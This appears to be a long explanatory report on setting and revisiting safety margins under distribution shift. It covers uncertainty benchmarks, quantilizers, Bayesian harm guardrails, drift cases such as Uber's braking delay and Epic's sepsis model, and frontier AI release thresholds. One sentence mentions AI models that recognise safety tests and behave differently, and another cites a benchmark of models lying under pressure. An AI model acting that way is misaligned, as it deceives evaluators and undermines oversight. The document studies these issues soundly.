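Measuring the shift also requires data from the new conditions. A team with enough recorded turns could calibrate on them directly and use a radius of about 29.7 metres, without declaring a budget. The budget is more useful if the team's recorded turns come from somewhere else. Errors across all kinds of driving were almost identical in Boston and Singapore, with 90th percentiles of 23.9 and 23.7 metres, so a budget measured in one city might work in the other.

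The form of the budget also matters. Long and colleagues tried a version that lets the error grow by any amount for 5% of vehicles and by up to 5 metres for the rest. The conformal method then needed a radius of 36.7 metres and covered 96.9% of turning vehicles.

### Priors and kernels

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. Suppose a system completes 300 trials without a failure. An engineer who initially considered all failure rates equally likely can be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.99%. A more optimistic engineer, whose prior is equivalent to another 1,000 trials without a failure, gets a limit of 0.23% from the same test.

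After 100,000 clean trials, the two limits would be almost identical. But more data reduces the influence of the prior only under conditions that the data include. Under other conditions, the answer depends mainly on the model's assumptions.

Tuning can greatly change the uncertainty estimates from a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that predicts from similar past cases. Its kernel determines how quickly the similarity between cases fades as they get further apart. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) used a Gaussian process to predict wear in a ship's engine at speeds above those in the training data. With the default kernel, its 95% intervals contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Tuning on the slower speeds selected a different kernel in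 every run, and the intervals then contained 80% of the true values. In a test on the heating needs of buildings with larger windows than any in the training data, tuning the kernel raised this share from 8% to 48%.

### Do uncertainty estimates survive a shift?

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with three grades of shift:

- **No shift:** the training and test cases come from the same conditions.
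- **Soft shift:** the conditions overlap, but the test cases are mostly of a kind that is less common in training.
- **Hard shift:** the test cases come from conditions with little or no training data. Examples are concrete older than 28 days, a power plant in its hottest hours, an engine with a new type of fault, and an air sensor's first winter.

Developers usually have to tune a method using only data from the original conditions, and every method here was tuned that way. The table gives average coverage for six of the methods, each with a target of 95%. Width is the average length of the interval under hard shift, as a share of the full range of outcomes.

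| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 56% |
| Ensemble of five neural networks | 96% | 91% | 60% | 41% |
| Conformal interval of constant width | 96% | 89% | 48% | 22% |
| NGBoost (decision trees that predict a normal distribution) | 88% | 81% | 40% | 15% |
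| Weighted conformal prediction, answered cases only | 96% | 95% | 88% | 36% |

No method that always gave an answer came close to 95% coverage under hard shift. The two Gaussian process methods did best on average, mostly by giving very wide intervals, but they were the worst two on the air sensor. Weighted conformal prediction gave no answer in 85% of cases. This is sensible in unfamiliar conditions, but someone else then has to decide what to do. The answers it did give weren't always reliable either. It answered for only a few of the older concrete samples, and its intervals covered just 67% of those.

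The constant-width interval resembles an ordinary tuned margin because it adds and subtracts the same amount everywhere. Under hard shift, it covered fewer cases than most of the methods that vary their width. On a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, it ranked in the middle overall and first on the concrete data. There was no statistically detectable difference between the methods' rankings on this score, although seven datasets provide little power to find one.

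Some of the methods based on decision trees did badly because a tree gives the same prediction for every input beyond its last dividing point. The trees were trained on buildings with glazing of up to 25%, so at 40% they predicted the same heating load as at 25%, about 22.8 kWh per square metre. The true average was 25.4, and the intervals covered between 2% and 4% of cases. A conformal correction couldn't help much, because it was calculated from buildings on which the trees were accurate.

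The ensemble's intervals were usually wider where its errors were larger, but they were too narrow overall. Multiplying them by some factor might restore coverage, but that factor would be another tuned number. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a factor chosen on the original data would work after the shift.

Every method in the benchmark has settings that developers can tune, such as the size of each network and the learning rate for the ensemble, or the spread of the prior for a Bayesian neural network. Tuning improved results under the original conditions, and the gain in validation helped to predict the gain under soft shift. Under hard shift, the uncertainty models had the same weakness as a tuned margin: the gain in validation no longer predicted the gain after the shift (a rank correlation of 0.04), and the tuned version beat the default in only 49% of cases. Average coverage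 across the methods that always answer ranged from 40% to 75% with tuned settings and from 37% to 73% with default ones.

### A robot with two thresholds

Uncertainty estimates can still be useful when they are imperfect. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) describes a safety system for robots that learn by trial and error. A neural network called a safety critic estimates the risk that a proposed movement will lead to an accident, and how well its training data support that estimate. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a separate program moves the robot to a safer position.

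In one simulated task, the robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Shithil and Liu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs that the critic flagged and the share of safe runs that it allowed. After they changed the appearance and arrangement of the scene, SEVI scored 0.80, an ensemble scored 0.74, and a critic that estimated only risk scored 0.66. SEVI without its uncertainty threshold also scored 0.66, so the improvement came from using the uncertainty.

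SEVI had scored 0.93 before the change, so the shift still made it less reliable. In a task with a real robot and a USB connector, it detected only 57% of unsafe runs after a shift. It nevertheless averaged 15 unsafe events during training, compared with 35 for a risk-only critic that used the same recovery program. A method trained with a constraint penalty averaged 37, but it had no recovery program, so part of its difference from SEVI may be unrelated to uncertainty.

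The extra protection required tuning a second threshold. Shithil and Liu set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each task, then left them fixed. The uncertainty threshold was 0.56 for the blocks and 0.45 for the USB connector. The exact values were not critical, since changing both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task.

### Quantilizers

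Theoretical proposals for cautious AI agents also leave some numbers free. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, considers an agent that ranks possible actions with an imperfect score. The action with the highest score may be there because of an error, or because the score ignores a harmful side effect. A quantilizer avoids relying on the very top of the ranking:

1. Start with a base distribution of actions that are usually acceptable, such as those a person might take.
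2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as large, even if the score is completely wrong.

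Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary human actions would be disastrous. The quantilizer's risk per action is then at most 1 in 10,000 with q = 10% and at most 1 in 1,000 with q = 1%. If the scores are normally distributed, its average action scores 1.75 standard deviations above the base average at q = 10% and 2.67 at q = 1%. Lowering q from 10% to 1% therefore raises the average score by less than one standard deviation and the maximum risk tenfold.

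This protection is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed reward errors, a language model could meet such a limit and still give one-in-a-million answers 0.5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 1% could give them at most once in 10,000 answers.

Developers can calculate q by dividing the harm rate of the base distribution by the tolerated rate, but they have to know the base rate. By the 3/n rule, they would need to observe about 300,000 actions, all harmless, to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. If the agent moves to a setting where ordinary human actions are ten times as dangerous, its maximum risk also rises tenfold. The protection also weakens over several steps. With q = 1%, a harmful sequence of three actions could become a million times as likely as under the base distribution if the agent chooses each action separately.

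### Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an AI system acts. The guardrail assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates them as data arrive. It blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm.

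Suppose there are three theories. Theory A has a probability of 90% and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm from some action. Theory B has a probability of 8% and predicts 2%, and theory C has a probability of 2% and predicts 40%. The probability-weighted average of the predictions is about 1%, which would be far too low if C were true.

The guardrail instead uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more probable ones.

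| α | Plausible theories | Highest predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | A and B | 2% |
| 0.01 | A, B and C | 40% |

If the developers block actions with a predicted risk above 5%, the guardrail allows this action at α = 0.05 and blocks it at α = 0.01.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory).

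The proof covers some kinds of distribution shift, because it doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution. But it assumes that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior probability above zero. Nobody knows which theory is true, so developers can only calculate α by assuming a minimum prior probability for it. If they assume 1 in 1,000 and want 99% confidence, α must be below 0.00001.

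The researchers tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level causes a fatal explosion. The game has 1,024 possible reward rules, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Values in between did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. In practice, α worked much like a tuned setting.

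The tolerated risk is another free parameter, and it is easy to misread. When the limit was 10% per action, the death rate was high even with a guardrail that used the true theory. Bengio and colleagues calculate that taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of death. To keep the total risk at 1%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.04%.

Cohen and Hutter use a similar idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent collects the most probable models of the world until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. With the three theories above, β = 0.95 includes A and B, and β = 0.99 includes all three. The agent can also defer to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has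 never happened before, given an assumption about the models it considers. They call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic". The value of β reflects the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong, so a 95% pessimistic agent does not necessarily act safely 95% of the time.

### What a meaningful number adds

The defenders of tuning are right that all these methods leave something to choose, but people can discuss and check a number that has a meaning. For example, the shift budget of 8 metres was too small, because the measured difference was 9.5 metres. No similar measurement could show that a KL coefficient of 0.01 is too small, because its effect depends on the reward model.

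A meaningful number can also be easier to transfer. Suppose the van's operator buys a battery twice as large and plans 52 deliveries. The operator can keep the tolerated probability at 1% and use the formula to calculate the new reserve, which is 10.9 kWh. Under the same assumptions, copying the old reserve of 7.7 kWh would leave too little, and doubling it to 15.5 kWh would waste capacity.

But the advantage is smaller for some numbers than for others. A tolerated probability of failure is a judgement about acceptable risk, so data can't settle it and it should remain a human choice. A shift budget or the harm rate of a base distribution is a claim about the world that developers can test with the right data. The prior probability of the true theory is clearly defined but almost impossible to measure. Kernels and network sizes affect behaviour under new conditions but mean little to anyone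 outside the project.

Tuned settings also vary in how easy they are to interpret. A safety margin of 19.2 metres is in units any engineer understands, even if the developers found the value by trial and error. The lorry's penalty is also in familiar units once the haulier reads it as tonnes.

An interval with a clear meaning can also create false confidence. The intervals in the engineering benchmark were supposed to contain 95% of outcomes but sometimes contained none. A user who sees "95%" may trust the interval more than one labelled "prediction plus or minus 10", although both can fail under the same conditions.

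Lawal and colleagues conclude that guarantees beyond the available data need outside knowledge, such as physical laws or new measurements, and that without it the system should decline to predict. Such knowledge is easier to use when the numbers are in physical units. For example, an engineer can work out which turns the 31.1-metre circle covers. A vehicle that enters a bend of 30-metre radius at 25 km/h ends up about 27 metres from the straight-line model's prediction, inside the circle. At 30 km/h it ends up about 38 metres away, so the engineer would need a larger circle or a model that predicts turns.

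## Why do outdated margins go unnoticed, and what reveals them?

An outdated margin can go unnoticed because the number stays the same when the conditions behind it change. Engineers need other evidence to find out that it is outdated, and that evidence often arrives late or is hidden by averaging.

### The one-second delay in Uber's test cars

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had a setting called action suppression. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the software first waited one second. Uber had added the delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist and might brake or swerve violently in response. The operator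 was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact and began the delay. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, and it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

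By a basic physics estimate, braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed to 30–35 miles per hour. The reduction would have been small because a second setting limited how quickly the braking could build up. Uber quadrupled that limit after the crash, and the higher limit would have brought the impact speed below 25 miles per hour.

The safety of the delay depended on how attentive the operator was. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A one-second delay is riskier with one person in the car than with two, but the software did not take the number of people as an input and would wait one second in either case.

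The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later shortened the delay in steps, checking the effect, and then removed it. It also brought back the second operator and limited test speeds to 25 miles per hour. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at that speed. When Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The improvement came from better tracking and prediction, so the simulation provides little evidence about the delay itself.

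### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. At the University of Michigan, with an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases between late 2018 and late 2019, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Missed patients trigger no alert, so staff can count them only by reviewing the records afterwards. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who thought that Epic's own, more favourable analysis was not wrong, but that it relied on billing codes to identify sepsis cases.

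Too many alerts are much easier to notice than too few. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) applied the same threshold of 6 before and during the first wave of COVID-19. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

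Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems and found it more accurate than the original in all four. However, the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one to the other would perform very differently. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

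Even this study could not count every miss. Epic advises against relying on the new score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, and the study left them out. A threshold that catches 60% of the other cases catches about 42% of all cases. The study also counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so it could not count a patient as a miss if nobody suspected or treated the sepsis.

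Some outcomes take years to observe. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* describes a system for patients with a form of leukaemia. The patients' outcomes become available only after two years, so the developers monitor the system's inputs in the meantime.

### Averages that hide a decline

The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to predict which patients will die or need hospital care within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the algorithm's scores for more than 5 million veterans a year. Several of the agency's offices treat veterans with scores in the top tenth as high risk.

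| | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged as high risk | 1.82% | 1.42% |
| Correctly not flagged | 88.05% | 88.45% |
| Wrongly flagged | 8.17% | 8.57% |
| Missed | 1.94% | 1.54% |

The algorithm classified 89.87% of veterans correctly in both years, but the share of flagged veterans who died or went to hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this period added about 18,000 false alarms. Fewer veterans had either outcome in the later year, so there were more false alarms and fewer misses, which left overall accuracy unchanged. The number of alerts didn't reveal the problem either, because a threshold set at the top tenth flags a tenth of patients whatever their actual risk.

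An average can also hide poor performance in one group, as it did with the car in fog. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the original sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate medical AI, therefore recommends monitoring subgroups separately.

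### Reactors that pass every review

Nuclear plants can lose margin through a series of approved changes. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) responded to experts' concerns about power uprates (running a reactor above its original output), longer plant lifetimes and more intensive use of fuel. Such changes can reduce the original safety margins even if the plant still meets every rule, and their combined effect can be larger than the sum of their separate effects.

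Nuclear regulators set limits on quantities such as the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, which must stay below 1,204°C in the accidents that the plant's designers analysed. The limit is cautious, so there is a margin between it and actual damage. But the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) explains that there is generally no restriction on how close a calculated result may come to the limit.

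Suppose engineers expect a temperature of 950°C in a certain accident, with a standard deviation of 70°C, and the regulator requires the 95% quantile to stay below the limit. The quantile is 1,065°C, which passes. Over several years, the owner makes three changes that each add 40°C to the expected temperature. The quantile rises to 1,105, 1,145 and then 1,185°C, so each change passes. But the probability of exceeding the limit in such an accident rises from about 0.014% to 2.8%, or roughly 200-fold.

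The agency proposes tracking this probability across many possible accidents. Analysts multiply the frequency of each accident by the probability that it would exceed the limit, then add up the results. If the accident in the example happens once in 10,000 years, its contribution rises from once in 70 million years to once in 360,000 years. This total would reveal the erosion, but the agency's two trial applications covered only a few accident scenarios, and it expected wider use to need large numbers of simulations.

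### Optimisers that use up the margin

A plant owner has a commercial reason to turn spare margin into electricity. An optimisation program can also use up spare margin, without anyone deciding to reduce it. A power grid should keep working if any single line fails, a requirement engineers call N-1 security. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) used simulated grids to compare a simple rule for sharing out generation with a program that minimised its cost, with the same electricity demand for both. Under the simple rule, 30% of single-line failures would have overloaded another line, compared with 61% under the cost-minimising program.

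The program stayed within the limits it was given, but these covered only a grid with all its lines working. Nothing rewarded it for leaving spare capacity, which costs money, in case of a failure. Measurements taken under the old rule therefore made the grid look safer than it was under the new one. Similarly, AI models that recognise safety tests and behave differently in them can look safer than they are.

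### Testing whether the inputs have changed

The easiest check is to compare new inputs or model outputs with old ones. This doesn't require true outcomes, so it can give a warning long before the errors are known.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to check whether scores have shifted. At every score, it compares the share of old cases below that score with the share of new cases below it, and takes the largest gap. If the old sample is very large, a gap among n new cases is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds about 1.36/√n. In the sepsis study, the share of patients below the alert threshold fell from 91% to 79%. That 12-point gap is significant with about 130 patients, fewer than a large hospital has on one day. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 4,600 patients.

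The test is harder to apply to images, which contain thousands of pixels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared several approaches in *Failing Loudly* (2019). Running the images through an already trained classifier and testing its outputs worked best overall.

These tests take almost no effort to run, but someone has to investigate the alarms. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes, and with millions of records it also flags differences too small to matter. Kolla and colleagues instead looked for inputs that had shifted by at least a tenth of a standard deviation, and found 19. Most of these shifts occurred between 2019 and 2020. Retraining the algorithm without the inputs they linked to the decline did not reduce it, so knowing which inputs had changed did not give them a fix. As with the digital assistant, tests on inputs also cannot detect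 a conditional shift.

### Thresholds that follow recent errors

If true outcomes arrive quickly, a system can adjust its own threshold after each one. Gibbs and Candès introduced a widely used method, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. The system has a target miss rate α, but sets its margin using a working rate a, which it updates after every case:

new a = old a + γ × (α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working rate and widens the next margin. A success raises it slightly and narrows the margin.

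For example, suppose a courier company promises each parcel by the forecast time plus a margin, and accepts that 10% will be late. Its forecast errors have had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, so the margin is 12.8 minutes. Roadworks then double the standard deviation to 20 minutes without the company knowing. With γ = 0.05, each late parcel lowers the working rate by 4.5 percentage points and each punctual one raises it by 0.5.

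| Parcel | Working rate | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 12.8 minutes | Late |
| 2 | 5.5% | 16.0 minutes | On time |
| 3 | 6.0% | 15.5 minutes | Late |
| 4 | 1.5% | 21.7 minutes | On time |
| 5 | 2.0% | 20.5 minutes | On time |
| 6 | 2.5% | 19.6 minutes | Late |
| 7 to 11 | −2.0% to 0% | Unlimited | No promise |
| 12 | 0.5% | 25.8 minutes | |

By the twelfth parcel, the margin is close to the 25.6 minutes that the new conditions require, although nobody has entered the roadworks into the system. To reach that margin, the system made no promise for five parcels, which the method counts as successes because an unlimited margin can't be exceeded.

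Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change. In this example, it is within 19 percentage points of 10% after 100 parcels and within 1.9 points after 1,000. This is an average over time, so a week of overly wide margins can offset a week with too many misses. The step size γ is another number that has to be tuned, because a small value makes the margin adapt slowly and a large one makes it fluctuate.

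The method depends on learning the outcome of each case soon afterwards. A courier knows within the hour whether a parcel was late, but each correction to the veterans' algorithm would have to wait 90 days.

### Auditing a random sample

Manoharan's grid study tested a fixed historical threshold and an adaptive one, then replaced both with continual audits. To check N-1 security exactly, an operator has to fully simulate the failure of each line, which is too slow to repeat after every change to the grid's settings. So operators use a quick approximation to score how dangerous each failure would be, and skip the full simulation for low-scoring failures. The study's target was for at most 15% of the skipped failures to cause an overload.

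The historical method chose the highest threshold that had met this limit on past data. Manoharan then increased the load on three public test networks, with 118, 300 and 1,354 connection points. The threshold still met the limit on the 300-point network. On the other two, between 50% and 86% of the skipped failures would have caused an overload. Adaptive conformal inference did better but also exceeded the limit on both. On the largest network under the increased load, one group of failures would all cause overloads, but 97% of them had scores that predicted none. Any threshold low enough to exclude them would also exclude nearly all the other failures.

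The audited method chooses a new threshold for each operating point of the grid:

1. Score every possible line failure with the quick approximation.
2. Pick some of the failures at random, regardless of score, and simulate them in full.
3. Raise the threshold step by step. At each step, use the sampled failures below it to calculate an upper confidence limit on the share that cause overloads. Stop before this limit first exceeds 15%.
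4. Simulate every failure above the threshold in full, and skip the unsampled ones below it.

With at least 90% probability, no more than 15% of the failures below the threshold cause overloads. This guarantee holds no matter how misleading the scores are, because the sample is random and comes from the current state of the grid. If the scores are misleading, the operator only has to run more simulations.

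Manoharan compared the audit with other ways of screening on the largest network.

| Which failures the operator skips | Skipped failures that would cause an overload | Share simulated in full |
|---|---|---|
| Those the approximation rates as safe | 33.5% | 1% |
| The same, with a 10% safety buffer | 33.6% | 1% |
| Those below the historical threshold | 67.1% | 0% |
| All but the worst-rated 47% | 6.8% | 47% |
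| Those below the audited threshold | 1.1% | 47% |

The 10% buffer, an ordinary safety margin, made no useful difference. Simulating the worst-rated 47% also met the limit, but the operator would not have known in advance that 47% was enough.

For the 15% limit, the audit needs at least 15 sampled failures below the threshold, all without an overload, before the operator can skip any simulations. A 5% limit requires 45. Manoharan's version needs 27 for the 15% limit because it tries eight sample sizes and corrects for choosing among them. Across the three networks, it avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations. With a 5% limit, it avoided none on the smallest network, which has too few lines for a large enough sample. When the cost-minimising program controlled the 300-point grid, the audit kept the overload rate among skipped failures at 4.3%, but the operator had to simulate 84% of all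 failures. With a historical threshold, the rate rose to 16.6%.

The results are good, but they come from test networks with artificial loads and cover only overheated lines, not voltage problems. A limit of 15% is also loose for a grid, and the audit does not guarantee that any particular skipped failure is safe.

The audit is practical mainly because a full simulation of the 300-point network provides an answer to check against in about 12 milliseconds. Manoharan treats that answer as correct, so the audit would miss an error in the grid model itself. Most AI systems have no such simulator. An auditor would need about 540 randomly chosen high-risk patients and a 90-day wait to have an 80% chance of detecting the decline in the veterans' algorithm. Smaller changes require larger samples, which is why the digital assistant's monitor usually missed a 2.5% shift.

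### Expiry dates for settings

An expiry date forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem. If changes happen at random times, a yearly review finds them after six months on average. The main drawback is the staff time each review takes, including those that find nothing wrong. The veterans' algorithm was trained on data from 2016 but only came into use in January 2019, so a two-year limit on the age of the data would have expired around when it launched. Kolla and colleagues call for audits to recertify such algorithms.

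How often a margin needs review depends on how fast conditions change. Bridge codes can go years between recalibrations, while the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled within weeks. So it makes sense for a setting to expire after certain events as well as on a date. Uber, for example, could have required a new review of its one-second delay whenever it changed the number of operators. American nuclear rules already include a test for whether a plant change needs the regulator's review, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency proposes extending this approach to a wider range of accidents. Such a review has to compare the plant with its original design as well as with its state before the latest change. Otherwise, each of the three 40-degree steps in the earlier example would look acceptable on its own.

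Developers also have to decide what happens when a setting expires. Switching off a sepsis alert removes whatever protection it still gave. The hospitals that adopted Epic's second model kept calculating the first model's scores without showing its alerts, which let researchers compare the two models on the same patients. The researchers would have preferred to test both models silently before either raised an alert, but the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients.

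## How are margins set when frontier models are released?

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test each new model, add a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and then decide whether to release it, add safeguards or hold it back. They have much less evidence than bridge engineers do, because each model is new and the disasters that most worry developers have not happened.

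### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability above which a developer will not release a model without stronger safeguards. It might be a score on a test of the laboratory skills needed to make a biological weapon. Testers may miss some of what the model can do, and the model may improve after the test. Developers can therefore leave a buffer between the score at which they act and the higher score they consider dangerous.

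Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points and the developer tests it every six months. In the past, better prompts, new tools and further training have added 10 points between tests on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Testers have also missed about 5 points of ability, with a standard deviation of 3. If the two amounts are independent and normally distributed, their total has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. A buffer that covers this total 95% of the time is 15 + 1.645 × 5 = 23.2 points, so the developer should add safeguards once a model scores about 37.

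Another developer might choose a 23-point buffer because it has worked so far. Both buffers become outdated if progress speeds up. If models start to gain 20 points between tests, a model that scores just under 37 has a 64% chance of being dangerous before the next test.

A risk threshold limits the harm itself. For example, it might require the chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help to stay below 1% a year. Suppose 100 people a year try to use the model for such an attack, 5% of them get past the safeguards, and the model's help gives each of those an extra 0.1% chance of success. The risk is about 100 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.5% a year, half the limit. But each of the three estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. If that is the 95% range for each, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the 95% range for the risk is about 0.07% to 3.4%, so the developer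 can't tell whether the model meets the limit.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Bridge codes work similarly. Code writers use a target reliability to calculate the load factors, and engineers then apply only the factors.

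A stated risk threshold also makes a developer easier to hold to account. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer without one still decides how much risk is acceptable, but does so implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which outsiders find hard to scrutinise. Outsiders can see when a developer relaxes a stated limit.

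The main difficulty is estimating the risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, but that most AI standards date from before frontier models. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and software people use with it. These additions also affect capability thresholds, since a model that scores 30 points on its own might score 50 with a search engine.

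A buffer doesn't require anyone to guess how many people will attempt an attack. This helps with dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability, for which Doorn and Hansson consider safety factors indispensable. But a buffer on a biology test protects only against more ability of the kind the test measures, just as thicker steel protects only against some kinds of collapse.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

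The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* combines the two approaches. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale ("systemic") risk. They also sort models into risk tiers. They must define these tiers by capabilities and may add risk estimates to the definitions. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

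Measure 4.1 requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in:

- the sources of risk, such as capabilities that improve after the assessment
- the assessments, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, or the accuracy of similar assessments in the past
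- the safeguards, which people might circumvent, switch off or subvert.

The measure specifies no formula, minimum size or confidence level for the margin. A developer could calculate a buffer, as in the 60-point example, or choose a round number its experts consider reasonable, as long as it can justify the choice. The risk estimates can also be purely verbal, such as "moderate" or "critical".

Other parts of the Code call for information that would help to size the margin. Under Measure 1.1, signatories forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The forecast can be a probability distribution, which a developer could use to estimate progress between assessments. A developer could also calculate a margin from past accuracy, which the Code mentions. Suppose it has recorded how far ten earlier assessments fell short of what users later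 achieved with the models. A margin equal to the largest shortfall will cover the next one with probability 10/11, or 91%, if the next assessment is exchangeable with the other ten. That is doubtful if the new model or the testing method is very different.

Safeguards are probably the hardest of the three to cover with a numerical margin. People who want to misuse a model look for the weakest point and share what they find, so a safeguard that stopped 99% of attempts last year may stop a much smaller share this year.

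Measure 7.2 addresses the problem of safety margins that stay in use after their assumptions stop holding. Before release, each signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and describes the safety margins in detail. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. In the 60-point example, the developer would have to state that the buffer assumes a gain of about 10 points between tests. The campus vehicle's settings file had no such note about its half-metre margin.

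Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, further training, new tools, a serious incident, and developments that cast doubt on the tests themselves. Before releasing a deliberate change to a model, the developer must complete a new assessment and update the report. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed.

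The Code therefore sets a regular review date for a margin's justification and lists events that trigger an earlier review. Most of the systems in the previous section had less than this, but a developer still has to notice the event. The public may also be unable to check the margins, because the full reports go to the AI Office and developers only have to publish summaries where necessary.

### The numbers that developers publish

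Few developers have published a numerical limit for release. The clearest examples come from xAI, the company behind the Grok models. In the December version of its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) set two:

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries in an internal set of biology and chemistry questions.
- The model must be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

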